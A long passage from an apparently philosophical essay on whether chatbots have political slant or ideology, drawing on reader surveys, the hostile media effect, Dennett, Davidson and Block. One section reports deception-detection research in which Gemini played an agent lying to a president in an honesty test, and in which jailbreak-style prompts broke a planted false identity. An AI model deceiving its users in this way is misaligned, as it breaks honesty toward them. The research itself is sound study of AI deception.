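Fox Business reported that OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a lean towards the Democrats. Respondents saw it as leaning that way on 27 topics and neither way on three. Google's gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 averaged −0.02, and respondents saw it as leaning towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and neither way on 21.

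An average over readers can hide as much as an average over questions. Suppose readers score a left-wing slant as −1, no slant as 0 and a right-wing slant as 1. An average of −0.17 could mean that 17 readers in 100 saw a left-wing slant and 83 saw none, or that 58 saw a left-wing slant, 41 saw a right-wing one and one saw neither. If slant consists in what suitable readers perceive, defenders of this view have to say whether they mean the average, the majority or something closer to unanimity, because these can give the same model different labels.

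The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance and showed readers the new answers, which contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Readers found them less slanted and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to consider using the models. According to Polarization Research Lab, perceived slant fell most among Republicans. Because readers didn't know which model had written an answer, they must have been responding to something in the text.

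It is less clear what the readers were responding to. One neutral answer about the death penalty, from a Google model, gave strong arguments for both sides, so readers had good reason to find it fairer. But a model could also add phrases like "complex" and "careful consideration" to an answer that still leaves out one side's best argument. If readers found that answer neutral too, a defender of the view would have to accept that a few soothing words had removed its slant, or say that the readers had missed something.

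The ranking of companies changed when Hall and his colleagues repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Respondents rated Grok, xAI's model, furthest to the left, and Gemini was the only model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in every model, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five.

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested newer models. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the newspaper based its test on earlier work by the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers but had journalists rate the answers, rather than members of the public. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 per cent of the answers from GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides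 93 per cent of the time. The journalists had a narrower task than the public because they recorded whose arguments an answer contained, which is closer to counting than to reporting an impression.

### Whether readers mistook facts for slant

A reader might call an answer left-wing simply because it reports a fact that the right dislikes. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think this explains their results, because most of their topics involved conflicts between values that facts cannot resolve, and because Democrats and independents, like Republicans, saw slant on many topics.

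The point about values is convincing for the death penalty but less so for tariffs, where much of the dispute is about what tariffs do to prices and jobs. The LessWrong post criticizes a report that scored ChatGPT as left-leaning on these grounds, arguing that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm and that relying on it doesn't make an answer left-wing. The post also objects to questions where the supposedly conservative answer is not really a conservative position. Most conservatives would not say that America needs authoritarianism, so rejecting that claim is poor evidence of left-wing bias.

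Agreement between the parties shows that partisan resentment alone did not produce the result, but it doesn't show that readers separated facts from slant. A Democrat may recognise her party's way of talking about tariffs in an answer and mark the answer as favouring Democrats, even though she believes all of it. Members of both parties know which opinions belong to which side, as Converse would have expected of people who follow politics, and they can apply that knowledge to true statements as easily as to false ones.

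Hall himself told Harrison that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral, or a correct one as not neutral. He also warned that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. In his essay he recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. These points count against using perceived slant as the only measure of quality, since a neutral answer can still be a bad one, but they leave open whether slant is anything more than what readers perceive.

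### Even-handed articles that both sides resent

In 1985, Vallone, Ross and Lepper found that partisans saw even-handed news coverage as biased against their own side, while people without strong views saw it as neutral. Researchers call this the hostile media effect. Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski's *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) lists replications on topics from abortion to global warming and cites a meta-analysis that found a robust effect of small to moderate size.

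The hostile media effect can explain only part of the slant that American readers saw in chatbots. If the answers had been even-handed and the effect were the only cause, Democrats should have seen a right-wing slant, but they saw a left-wing one, which favoured their own side. The effect may well explain why Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did.

Suppose readers without strong views place an answer at −2, and partisans see it as one point further towards their opponents. Republicans place it at −3 and Democrats at −1, so the average of the two parties is −2, the same as the uncommitted readers' rating. If Republicans shift it by two points and Democrats still shift it by one, Republicans place it at −4 and the average is −2.5. Surveying both parties therefore cancels out hostility only when it is equally strong on both sides. To check whether it is, researchers need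 readers without a stake or a measure of slant that doesn't depend on readers.

How hostile a text seems also depends on who readers think wrote it. Huh and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Gunther and Liebhart in which partisans read the same article about genetically modified food. The hostile media effect was strong when the supposed author was a journalist but disappeared when it was a student.

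Huh and colleagues ran a similar test with AI, giving 1,197 Americans, in two experiments, a balanced article on gun regulation that had supposedly appeared in USA Today. They told each participant that it was written by a human journalist, an AI, or the two together. Participants who thought an AI had written the article saw less hostility in it. This effect appeared only among people with negative or moderate attitudes towards AI, although the researchers had expected it mainly among people who liked AI. One explanation is that people assume a machine has no political loyalties.

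This result is awkward for a simple version of the view. Everyone read the same article text, so if slant is whatever readers perceive, the researchers made the article less slanted by changing the byline. However, the study did not test chatbot answers, and readers who have since heard politicians complain about "woke" AI may be less inclined to trust a machine.

### Warning readers that a model is against them

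In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much a warning can change people's responses to a chatbot. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with GPT-4.1 over three rounds of messages. Each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view without deceiving anyone.

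Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw only a waiting screen. Another read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their own side, so Republicans read about left-leaning newspapers and academic sources, while Democrats read about cable news and conservative websites. The last group read a reworded version of this warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. The researchers used only true statements and genuine photographs.

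After the conversation, participants placed ChatGPT on a five-point scale from strong right-wing bias to strong left-wing bias. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. Both partisan warnings made members of both parties more likely to think so, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The researchers used one version of one model, but their warnings led some people to see it as more left-wing and others as more right-wing.

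The partisan warnings, which suggested that the model was on the other side, also made it less persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger partisan warning, a 28 per cent reduction in persuasion. The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23 per cent. Among people who were firmly convinced at the start, 34.4 per cent reversed their view without a warning and 22.1 per cent did so after the stronger one. The general warning that the model might be biased in some way had almost no effect. The study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), puts the effect at about 0.03 points, well within the margin of error.

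Perceived slant therefore has consequences whether or not it is accurate, and a company could sensibly care about it for that reason alone. But the experiment doesn't show that different people saw different slants in the same words. Every group used the same model, but participants who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and this affected the model's later replies. Participants also gave their opinion of ChatGPT in general soon after reading the warning, so some may have repeated it without noticing any slant themselves. A cleaner test would show everyone the same answers and vary only the warning.

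### Whether readers can be mistaken

If slant is whatever readers perceive, readers as a group can never be wrong about it. That is hard to believe when a photograph of Altman has changed their opinion. Defenders of the view need to allow for error, and they can do so by comparing slant to colour. People who see a white wall under a red lamp may all say that it is red, but they are wrong, because red light is unsuitable for judging colour. A partisan warning may likewise create unsuitable conditions for judging slant.

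Suitable conditions include not telling readers which company made the model and showing them many of its answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey did well on both, since it hid the models' names and covered 30 topics. Its head-to-head comparisons also helped, because a reader who sees a single answer may not notice what it leaves out.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a slant that would be very hard to notice without a comparison. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users asked it the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. With memory on, the answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by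 a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

The shift is tiny and the results are preliminary. AI judges are also a doubtful substitute for people, since Hall and his colleagues found that the models they tested in 2025 often disagreed with human readers about slant. But a larger shift would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on what users notice. A Republican and a Democrat would each read answers tilted slightly toward their own side, without seeing the other's answers. Because they tend to find even-handed text hostile, the tilted answers might even seem neutral to them. Defenders can reply that suitable readers would see both sets of answers side by side and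 notice the tilt.

Readers should presumably also know the relevant facts. Otherwise they may take an accurate statement about tariffs for propaganda, or fail to notice that an answer has left out the main evidence for one side. The suitable reader is then well informed, has no stake in the outcome, doesn't know who wrote the text and has compared it with the alternatives. Few survey respondents fit that description, so a survey can provide evidence about what such a reader would say but can't establish it.

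Idealising the reader also invites an objection. When an ideal reader finds that an answer leans left, she can explain that it gives three arguments for abolishing the death penalty and none for keeping it. This suggests that the missing arguments make the answer slanted and that the reader merely notices them. Her judgement would then be evidence of the slant rather than its source. If defenders instead define the ideal reader as someone who always recognises slant, their account is circular, because it already defines slant as what that reader perceives.

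Defenders can reply that the reader's list of missing arguments doesn't determine how to weigh them, for example whether leaving out victims' families matters more than leaving out wrongful convictions. Her response combines such considerations into one verdict, and without responses like hers there may be no fact about how they add up. This reply works best for subtle cases, in which an answer mentions both sides but stresses one. It helps little with an answer that openly calls for abolition, because readers can see which side it takes without weighing anything.

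A less demanding reply is to use real readers from both parties instead of an ideal reader, and to count an answer as left-leaning only if both Democrats and Republicans judge it so. Hostility alone could not produce that agreement, because it pushes the two parties' judgements in opposite directions. By this standard, at most three of the five models in the late-summer survey leaned left, although respondents as a whole rated four as left-leaning. The standard is cautious and relies on judgements that researchers can collect.

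The cross-party standard still can't correct for mistakes that readers from both parties make. Hall and his colleagues plan to study how people perceive answers to questions with clear factual answers, and Hall suspects that a strictly factual tone may by itself come across as biased. If readers from both parties called a plain and accurate answer left-wing, defenders of the standard would have to accept that the answer leans left. Anyone who thinks those readers would be wrong must be using another standard of slant.

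## The view that ideology is a pattern in what the model does

We can test whether readers are right about a model's slant by having them predict what it will say next. If people who call a model left-wing can predict its answers on rent control and school vouchers, and people who call it neutral can't, the label describes a pattern in the model's behaviour. Interpretivists hold that this is enough to make the label true, whatever happens inside the network and however the answers strike readers.

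### Belief as successful prediction

The view comes from a theory about belief in general. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes two common ideas of what having a belief is like. Some people compare it to having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at. Others compare it to having style or talent, which depends on the interests of the person judging. Dennett takes something from each. He thinks belief is perfectly objective, but that observers can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and seeing whether their predictions succeed.

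The observer uses what a system has encountered to work out what it ought to believe, and its needs to work out what it ought to want, then allows for some forgetfulness and bad reasoning. Dennett remarks that nobody can predict the exact words of a politician's speech this way, but an observer may be very confident that the politician will side with the unions against his party. A political label for a language model also has to predict general positions rather than exact words, because the wording of a reply depends partly on chance.

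According to Dennett, having a belief just means that the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour includes it. He admits that this seems to count too many things as believers. An observer could treat the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody already knew that it would, and the observer chose the belief and the desire to fit.

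Some ideology labels could be as empty as the lectern's beliefs. If a chatbot declined every political question, an observer might call it a staunch conservative that values discretion above everything else. Every refusal would fit that label, but anyone could have predicted the refusals without it.

### Why the pattern is objective

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the worry that Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone would have no use for the intentional stance. On this view, perhaps people have beliefs only in the eyes of less gifted observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something. They could foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they saw that he was ordering shares, they would not realise that a different broker, using different words, would have had the same effect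 on the market.

Engineers with a model's weights and unlimited time would be in the Martians' position. They could calculate the probability of every word in a reply about rent control without thinking about politics. But they would not learn from this that thousands of differently worded replies would all have supported rent control, or that the model will probably support a higher minimum wage too.

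Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives an exact test for when a pattern exists, adapted from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. One example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, that form black and white bars ten dots wide, with some stray dots of the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no choice per dot. Describing the bars and then listing the strays takes fewer. The more strays there are, the longer their list becomes, and once about half the dots are the wrong colour, describing the bars saves nothing.

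Dennett points out that a sender could send a name in place of each picture only if the receiver had a name for every possible picture, and there are so many possible pictures that the names would have to be as long as the full lists. For the same reason, telling someone that a model has "typical Gemini politics" helps only if they have already seen Gemini's answers. "Left-leaning" is more useful because most listeners know roughly which positions left-wing people take.

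Dennett's other illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three will be on, and any other square will be off. One arrangement of five "on" squares, called a glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Gliders and movement aren't part of the rules, and nothing on the grid is hidden. Yet someone who knows how a glider moves can predict where it will be after a hundred steps without working out the state of any square along the way. The prediction is slightly risky, since other squares that are on may break up the glider.

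### How the pattern differs from an inner state

No hidden variable makes a glider travel in the Game of Life. Similarly, a model's lean could be the combined effect of billions of parameters, with nothing inside the model that stands for left or right. But Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett calls an "industrial-strength" realist, thought beliefs were real only if the pattern people see in behaviour matched a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that the existence of each pattern is a separate empirical claim. He regards the pattern in behaviour as established beyond doubt, and the matching pattern in the brain as a reasonable guess that may turn out to be false.

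*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the difference with chess. A program that chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. Its opponents can learn to expect this. But the program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks, because each one may result from a separate search. An interpretivist would therefore not be troubled that Tam failed to remove Llama's lean by removing one political direction from its activations.

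A trait realist may object that a pattern can only summarise answers, whereas people who say "it backed rent control because it leans left" mean to explain an answer. Dennett thinks predictive patterns do explain. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its typography does. He argues that discovering such a regularity means discovering a cause. But the sign's meaning is a feature of what people see, so the matching claim about a model is that the political content of a question affects the answer. To show that the model's lean also affects the answer, researchers would have to compare models that differ in lean but otherwise behave alike.

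### How the pattern differs from an impression

Dennett also argues against Richard Rorty, who, he says, thought the pattern existed only in the eyes of its beholders. Many people agree with astrologers about the pattern they see in human affairs, yet Dennett writes that nobody has ever got rich by betting on it, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Similarly, the warnings about Sam Altman changed people's opinion of ChatGPT but would not have helped anyone predict its answers.

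Betting also gives clear results for two of the imaginary chatbots. The newspaper's chatbot leans left while its hidden list is in place, because anyone who bet on left-wing answers would win. The chatbot with the crude word filter doesn't lean left, because people who think it does would lose money betting on its answers to policy questions.

### Davidson and charity

An observer has to know what a model's words mean before he can predict its opinions. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asks how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the circle such an interpreter faces in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. He has to know what the speaker believes to find out what a sentence means, and he has to know what the sentence means to find out what the speaker believes.

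Davidson's solution is to hold belief steady while studying meaning. Suppose a stranger accepts a sentence whenever it is raining and rejects it whenever it is dry. If the interpreter assumes that the stranger is usually right about the weather, the interpreter can conclude that the sentence probably means that it is raining. Assuming that a speaker is usually right is called the principle of charity. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, stresses that Davidson considers charity necessary, because an interpreter who allowed that the stranger might be wrong about everything could never begin to interpret what the stranger says.

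Political words make interpretation circular even in a familiar language. If a model says that taxes should be fair, it may mean that the rich should pay a higher rate or that everyone should pay the same rate. The observer can't tell which without knowing the model's other opinions, many of which also use words like "fair". Questions about particular policies help, because "the top rate should rise to 50 per cent" leaves less room for interpretation.

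Charity can also mislead observers about politics. Interpreters can safely assume that a speaker is right about the rain, because they can look out of the window. But observers who assume that a model is right about fairness will credit it with their own view, whether they are left-wing or right-wing. Charity also involves assuming that a speaker is broadly consistent. Observers need to assume that a model which opposes a tax doesn't also support it. But if they also assume that its opinions on tax, guns and abortion form a familiar package, they are assuming that it has the ideology they set out to look for.

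### Why an ideology is harder to establish than a belief

If a man thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry, an observer who assumes he is rational can predict that he will take an umbrella. That assumption helps much less with attributing an ideology, which involves a claim about how many attitudes fit together. An observer cannot infer from rationality alone that someone who supports gun control also supports a higher minimum wage. As Converse saw, such predictions rely on knowing which opinions go together in a particular population, such as Americans in the 2020s.

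Dennett separates group averages, such as that Democrats tend to favour welfare programmes, from facts about one person, such as that she likes to bring her queen out early in chess. He intends the intentional stance to capture facts about individuals. An ideology label applies a group average to an individual, so it fails whenever the individual combines opinions in an unusual way, as Converse's Socialist did. A language model learned from text by people who mostly hold the usual combinations, so there is reason to expect those combinations in its answers. But developers then train it further, which may change its opinions on only some topics.

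An interpretivist could look for a value that makes the connections between a model's positions rational. A model that cares about equality has a reason to support rent control, progressive taxes and public health insurance, and an observer can infer these positions from that value without consulting a poll. But concern for equality implies little about nuclear power or gun control. It may therefore be easier to establish that a model is egalitarian than that it is left-leaning, though "egalitarian" covers fewer political positions.

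"Left-leaning" names a real pattern only if it shortens the description of what a model does. Suppose an observer has sorted a model's answers to 100 policy questions into left and right. "Left, except on questions 12, 40 and 77" is much shorter than a list of all 100 answers, but listing 45 exceptions would save almost nothing. If most of the exceptions concern crime and trade, "left, except on crime and trade" describes a real pattern, and "left-leaning" leaves out part of it.

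On this view, an ideological label should also predict the model's answers to questions that the observer didn't use to choose the label, and what the model writes in other work, such as essays and summaries. Dennett requires that a believer's behaviour be "reliably and voluminously predictable", and a questionnaire is a small sample of what a model does. An observer who calls a model left-wing after reading its 62 answers to the Political Compass may have described those answers well but still be unable to predict what the model would say about a new housing bill.

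Finally, the label has to predict the model's answers better than simpler descriptions do. Majorities of Americans take the liberal side on most policy questions, so a model that always gave the popular answer would look left-wing on many questionnaires. An observer who predicted the popular answer would do as well as one who predicted the left-wing answer, and wouldn't need to mention ideology. To tell which description is better, researchers have to include questions on which the left-wing answer is unpopular.

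### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. His example is a machine that holds conversations by finding the user's words in a huge table of all possible exchanges and giving the reply stored next to them. The machine could converse as sensibly as any person, but it only looks up replies.

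A political version of the machine would have a left-wing reply stored for every political question. Observers who called it left-wing would predict its replies perfectly, and by Dennett's standard it would have left-wing beliefs. If that seems absurd, then having an ideology must depend on something other than behaviour.

Part of the reply is that no such machine could exist. Smith and colleagues note that storing every output of GPT-3, a 2020 model, for every input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that language models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This shows that today's models are not Block's machine, but Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible.

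His example also matters in practice, because a model can work like a lookup table on some questions and not on others. Millière and Buckner warn that models sometimes succeed on a test because its questions, or similar ones, were in their training text. Well-known political questionnaires have been online for years, so a model might reproduce a common set of answers to them without favouring the same side anywhere else. Researchers can guard against this by writing new questions.

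*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, an interpretivist can agree that the machine is unintelligent and still judge intelligence by behaviour alone.

An interpretivist about ideology can reply more easily, by accepting that the lookup table leans left. A party manifesto can be left-wing even though nobody supposes that it thinks. Calling a text or a machine left-wing seems to require less of it than calling it intelligent. A critic may answer that a manifesto is left-wing only because its authors are. That explanation fits the table, since somebody must have chosen its replies, but it fits a language model less well, because nobody wrote most of its replies in advance. Block's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a model believes in equality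 than against the claim that it leans left. This reply departs from Dennett, who meant his account to cover belief in the fullest sense.

### When "agreeable" fits as well as "progressive"

Several descriptions may fit the same answers. Suppose a user remarks that poor children should surely get free school meals, and the model agrees. It may be progressive. It may be agreeable, and go along with whatever a user seems to think. Or it may be cautious, and choose the reply least likely to offend anyone. A hundred exchanges of this kind would leave all three descriptions equally good. Other requests can separate them:

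| Request | Progressive model | Agreeable model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user says poor children should surely get free school meals | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| A left-wing user asks for a speech in favour of abolishing private health insurance | writes it | writes it | gives both sides |
| A conservative user says taxes on the rich are surely too high | disagrees | agrees | gives both sides |

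Dennett mentions a comparison with code-breaking that explains why more evidence helps. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. In the same way, fewer descriptions will fit all of a model's responses when the requests are more varied. Real models will often fit a mixture of descriptions. The sycophancy that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found suggests some agreeableness, but an agreeable model can still lean left with a user who reveals nothing about themselves.

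More evidence may not always settle which of two interpretations is right. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the behaviour of a woman called Ella using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Each wins some bets that the other loses, and neither can find anything in the losses that would improve his account. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can differ more than that, because Jones and Brown make different predictions. Both may have found real patterns, with no further fact about which describes Ella's true beliefs, in which case the choice between them is practical.

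Suppose "progressive" and "agreeable" each predict 80 of a model's answers to 100 new requests, but miss different ones. On Dennett's view, both descriptions are true of the model. A company accused of political bias will prefer "agreeable" and its critics will prefer "progressive", and neither side is mistaken about the overall record. The label still isn't arbitrary, because "conservative" would predict far fewer of the answers. One description may also be clearly better for a particular purpose. For a conservative who wants to know how the model will treat him, the better description is the one that predicts more of its answers to conservative users.

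Dennett thinks that ties between interpretations hardly ever matter for people, because people are connected to the world in so many ways. A thermostat is easy to reinterpret. If someone wired it to a pump, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank, so little in the mechanism itself makes its states about heat. Every extra sense and ability rules out some interpretations. A chatbot that only exchanges text falls somewhere between a thermostat and a person. Smith and colleagues point out that an observer can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. Observers can usually assume that animals want food, safety and mates. They don't know what a chatbot wants, if it wants anything, and have little evidence except what it says. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as well as talk, such as software agents, because an action can contradict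 a statement.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind were interested in detecting when an AI system is deceiving people. To test a detection method, researchers need examples of lies, and to call a statement a lie they need to know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues adopt a pragmatic version of Dennett's account, on which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. They find the account hard to apply because a change of context so easily changes what a model seems to believe.

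In one experiment, researchers gave a 2025 version of Google's Gemini a system prompt saying it was Alibaba's model Qwen. Gemini kept identifying as Qwen unless the researchers gave it convincing evidence to the contrary or used prompts like those people use to get around a model's safety training. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the plain statement had changed the model's belief about itself, but allow that prompts may not always work this way.

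In other cases the model seemed to be acting. MASK, a test of honesty, places models in invented scenes. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It told the president that all the documents were secure, and added stage directions describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers told Gemini to stop role-playing in such scenes and describe itself, it almost always broke character.

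A system prompt that says "You are a conservative commentator" could lead a left-leaning model to play a conservative, or it could change the model's beliefs so that it leans right until someone removes the prompt. An interpretivist can only look for more behaviour to tell which has happened, such as whether the right-wing answers extend to topics that a commentator would never discuss and whether they continue after the user tells the model to stop role-playing. Sometimes these signs will conflict, and then there may be no fact about whether the model is pretending.

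A critic can go further and say that models have no ideology at all, because the ideology they seem to have changes with the context. An interpretivist can reply that many real patterns hold only under certain conditions. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, travels only if nothing gets in its way. "Leans left when an anonymous user asks in English and nobody has given it a role" is still much shorter than a list of the model's answers, and most users can learn from it what to expect. But every added condition makes the description longer. If it needed separate conditions for each language, role and choice of words, it would be no shorter than the list, and the critic would be right.

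The Qwen experiment doesn't settle how many conditions a political label needs. A model's name is a single fact, and little in an ordinary conversation conflicts with a false name. An ideology involves many answers, and a prompt that changed the model's name might not change its view of rent control. The shifts that other researchers found with personas, languages and the user's own politics are more direct evidence, and they suggest that a political label must include its conditions.

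### When to withdraw the label

An interpretivist can dismiss some wrong predictions as noise, but only up to a limit. Dennett's bettors allow for a certain rate of error before they choose their odds. Observers of a model should likewise decide before a test how many wrong predictions they will tolerate, because otherwise they can excuse any result afterwards.

An interpretation is also suspect if it needs far-fetched excuses. Dennett says that critics can refute an interpretation by driving its defenders to ever stranger stories, for example that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil and so didn't think the gun was loaded. Suppose an observer calls a model left-wing, but it opposes rent control, a wealth tax and a higher minimum wage. The observer might say that it opposes rent control because it thinks the policy hurts poor tenants, a view some people on the left hold. If he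 needs similar stories for the wealth tax and the minimum wage, he should give up the label, at least for economics.

He should also give up the label if it predicts new answers no better than the guess that the model will say whatever is popular. If "agreeable" predicts everything that "left-leaning" does, and also predicts how the answers change from one user to the next, he should use "agreeable" instead. Often he should just narrow the label. He can call a model left-wing on economics if it takes left-wing positions on tax and health but not on crime or immigration. If it takes left-wing positions on only one questionnaire, he should say only that it gave left-wing answers to that questionnaire.

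On this view, it would not count against the label if researchers searched the network and found no political direction, or if most readers saw no slant. But a new version of the model would reopen the question, because the observer's successful predictions were about the old one.

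## The view that the label is a convenient shorthand or a mistake

Some people call a model left-wing without believing that it has an ideology, however well the label predicts its answers. On this view, called instrumentalism, "left-leaning" is a handy way to say what answers to expect. Similarly, a driver can use "the sun goes down at eight" to work out when he will need his headlights, even though the sun doesn't travel round the Earth each day.

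Eliminativists also think that models have no ideology, but they want people to stop using the label. They might compare it to the old belief that bad air from marshes caused malaria. People who believed this could predict fairly well where the disease would strike, but covering up the smell would not have protected them from the mosquitoes that spread it. Similarly, a political label might predict some of a model's answers while misleading people about why the model gives them and how to change them.

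### Using the label without believing it

Suppose the label "left-leaning" correctly predicts 85 of a model's answers to 100 new policy questions. An interpretivist concludes that the model leans left, because in this view a lean is nothing more than a real pattern that is reliable enough. An instrumentalist accepts the same result but concludes only that the label is worth using.

An instrumentalist can choose labels by how useful they are, just as passengers use metro maps that get distances wrong because the maps show where to change trains. She can call a model "left-leaning" when advising voters and "agreeable" when advising developers, without asking which is true of it. But if someone calls the same model right-wing, she can't say he is mistaken about its ideology, only that his label is less useful for prediction.

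*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) comes close to this position. Its researchers prompted models with moral values and measured where their answers fell on a political map. Care and fairness generally moved the answers towards the libertarian left, and authority and purity towards the authoritarian right. Even so, the researchers deny that models "possess" ideologies in a human sense, and they describe the coordinates as "representational tendencies, not internal beliefs or positions". An interpretivist could agree that models lack ideologies in a human sense and still call the pattern an ideology in a weaker sense.

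*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) interprets Dennett's intentional stance as instrumentalist, a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Dennett himself makes the stronger, interpretivist claim.

### Scores for legislators

The best precedent for instrumentalism is how political scientists place legislators on a line. NOMINATE, which produced the congressional scores that Kim and colleagues used, puts legislators who vote alike close together and estimates how likely each one was to vote yes on each bill. The scores are useful even if legislators vote from party discipline as much as from conviction.

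NOMINATE scores can still mislead people about a legislator's views. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has a reputation as one of the most left-wing members of Congress, but NOMINATE places her among the moderate Democrats. Voteview, which publishes the scores, explains this by listing the votes she cast that the method gave less than a 40 per cent chance. On one of them, she was the only Democrat to vote no.

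A member of Congress who thinks a bill too timid votes no, just like a member who thinks it goes too far, and a scale based on roll-call votes treats both votes the same. UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* describes an attempt by Fowler and Lewis to correct for protest votes in House records from 1889 to 2022. They define a protest vote as one in which a member of the majority party opposes a bill that he or she would otherwise support. About 1 to 3 per cent of votes were protest votes, but correcting for them considerably changed some members' positions on the scale.

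The same thing could happen to a language model. Aldahoul and colleagues placed models by their votes on bills, so a model that voted against a health bill because it covered too few people might look more conservative than its reasons suggest. An instrumentalist can reply that the score summarises votes and that it would be careless to treat it as a summary of reasons.

### Scores for voters

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that ideology scores mislead much more often about ordinary citizens. He thinks the scores mostly measure how consistently someone takes one side, and that political scientists mistake this for how liberal or conservative the person's policy positions are. He imagines a district with five voters and five issues. In this version of his example, L marks a liberal position and C a conservative one, and the score is the share of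 liberal positions.

| | Health | Guns | Taxes | Abortion | Unions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | L | L | L | C | C | 0.6 |
| Voter 2 | C | L | L | L | C | 0.6 |
| Voter 3 | C | C | L | L | L | 0.6 |
| Voter 4 | L | C | C | L | L | 0.6 |
| Voter 5 | L | L | C | C | L | 0.6 |
| Majority | L | L | L | L | L | 1.0 |

A representative who follows the majority on every issue scores 1.0 and looks more liberal than everyone she represents. To match their scores, she would have to vote against the majority on any two issues. Similarly, if a chatbot gave the majority's answer to all five questions, a researcher comparing scores would find it further left than every voter in the district.

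Broockman also surveyed Americans on 12 issues, offering seven policies on each, from very liberal ones that few Democrats in Congress support to very conservative ones that few Republicans support. On the typical issue, about 45 per cent of people chose a policy more extreme than either party's usual position. He then computed ideology scores from 21 separate yes-or-no questions. People with middling scores were no more likely to choose moderate policies than those with extreme scores. Many people with middling scores held strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others.

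Other political scientists dispute this. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, conclude that most people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers really are centrists. But they infer this from the pattern of people's answers, whereas Broockman asked people to choose between moderate and extreme policies. The newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) argues that the word "moderate" doesn't help a campaign decide which positions to change, because voters who call themselves moderate want very different things.

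### How much one line captures

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used Broockman's data to estimate how much of people's opinions a single line can capture. About 500 people had answered the same 13 policy questions twice, in January and February 2014. The researchers treated each answer as the sum of three parts:

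answer = βθ + ν + ε

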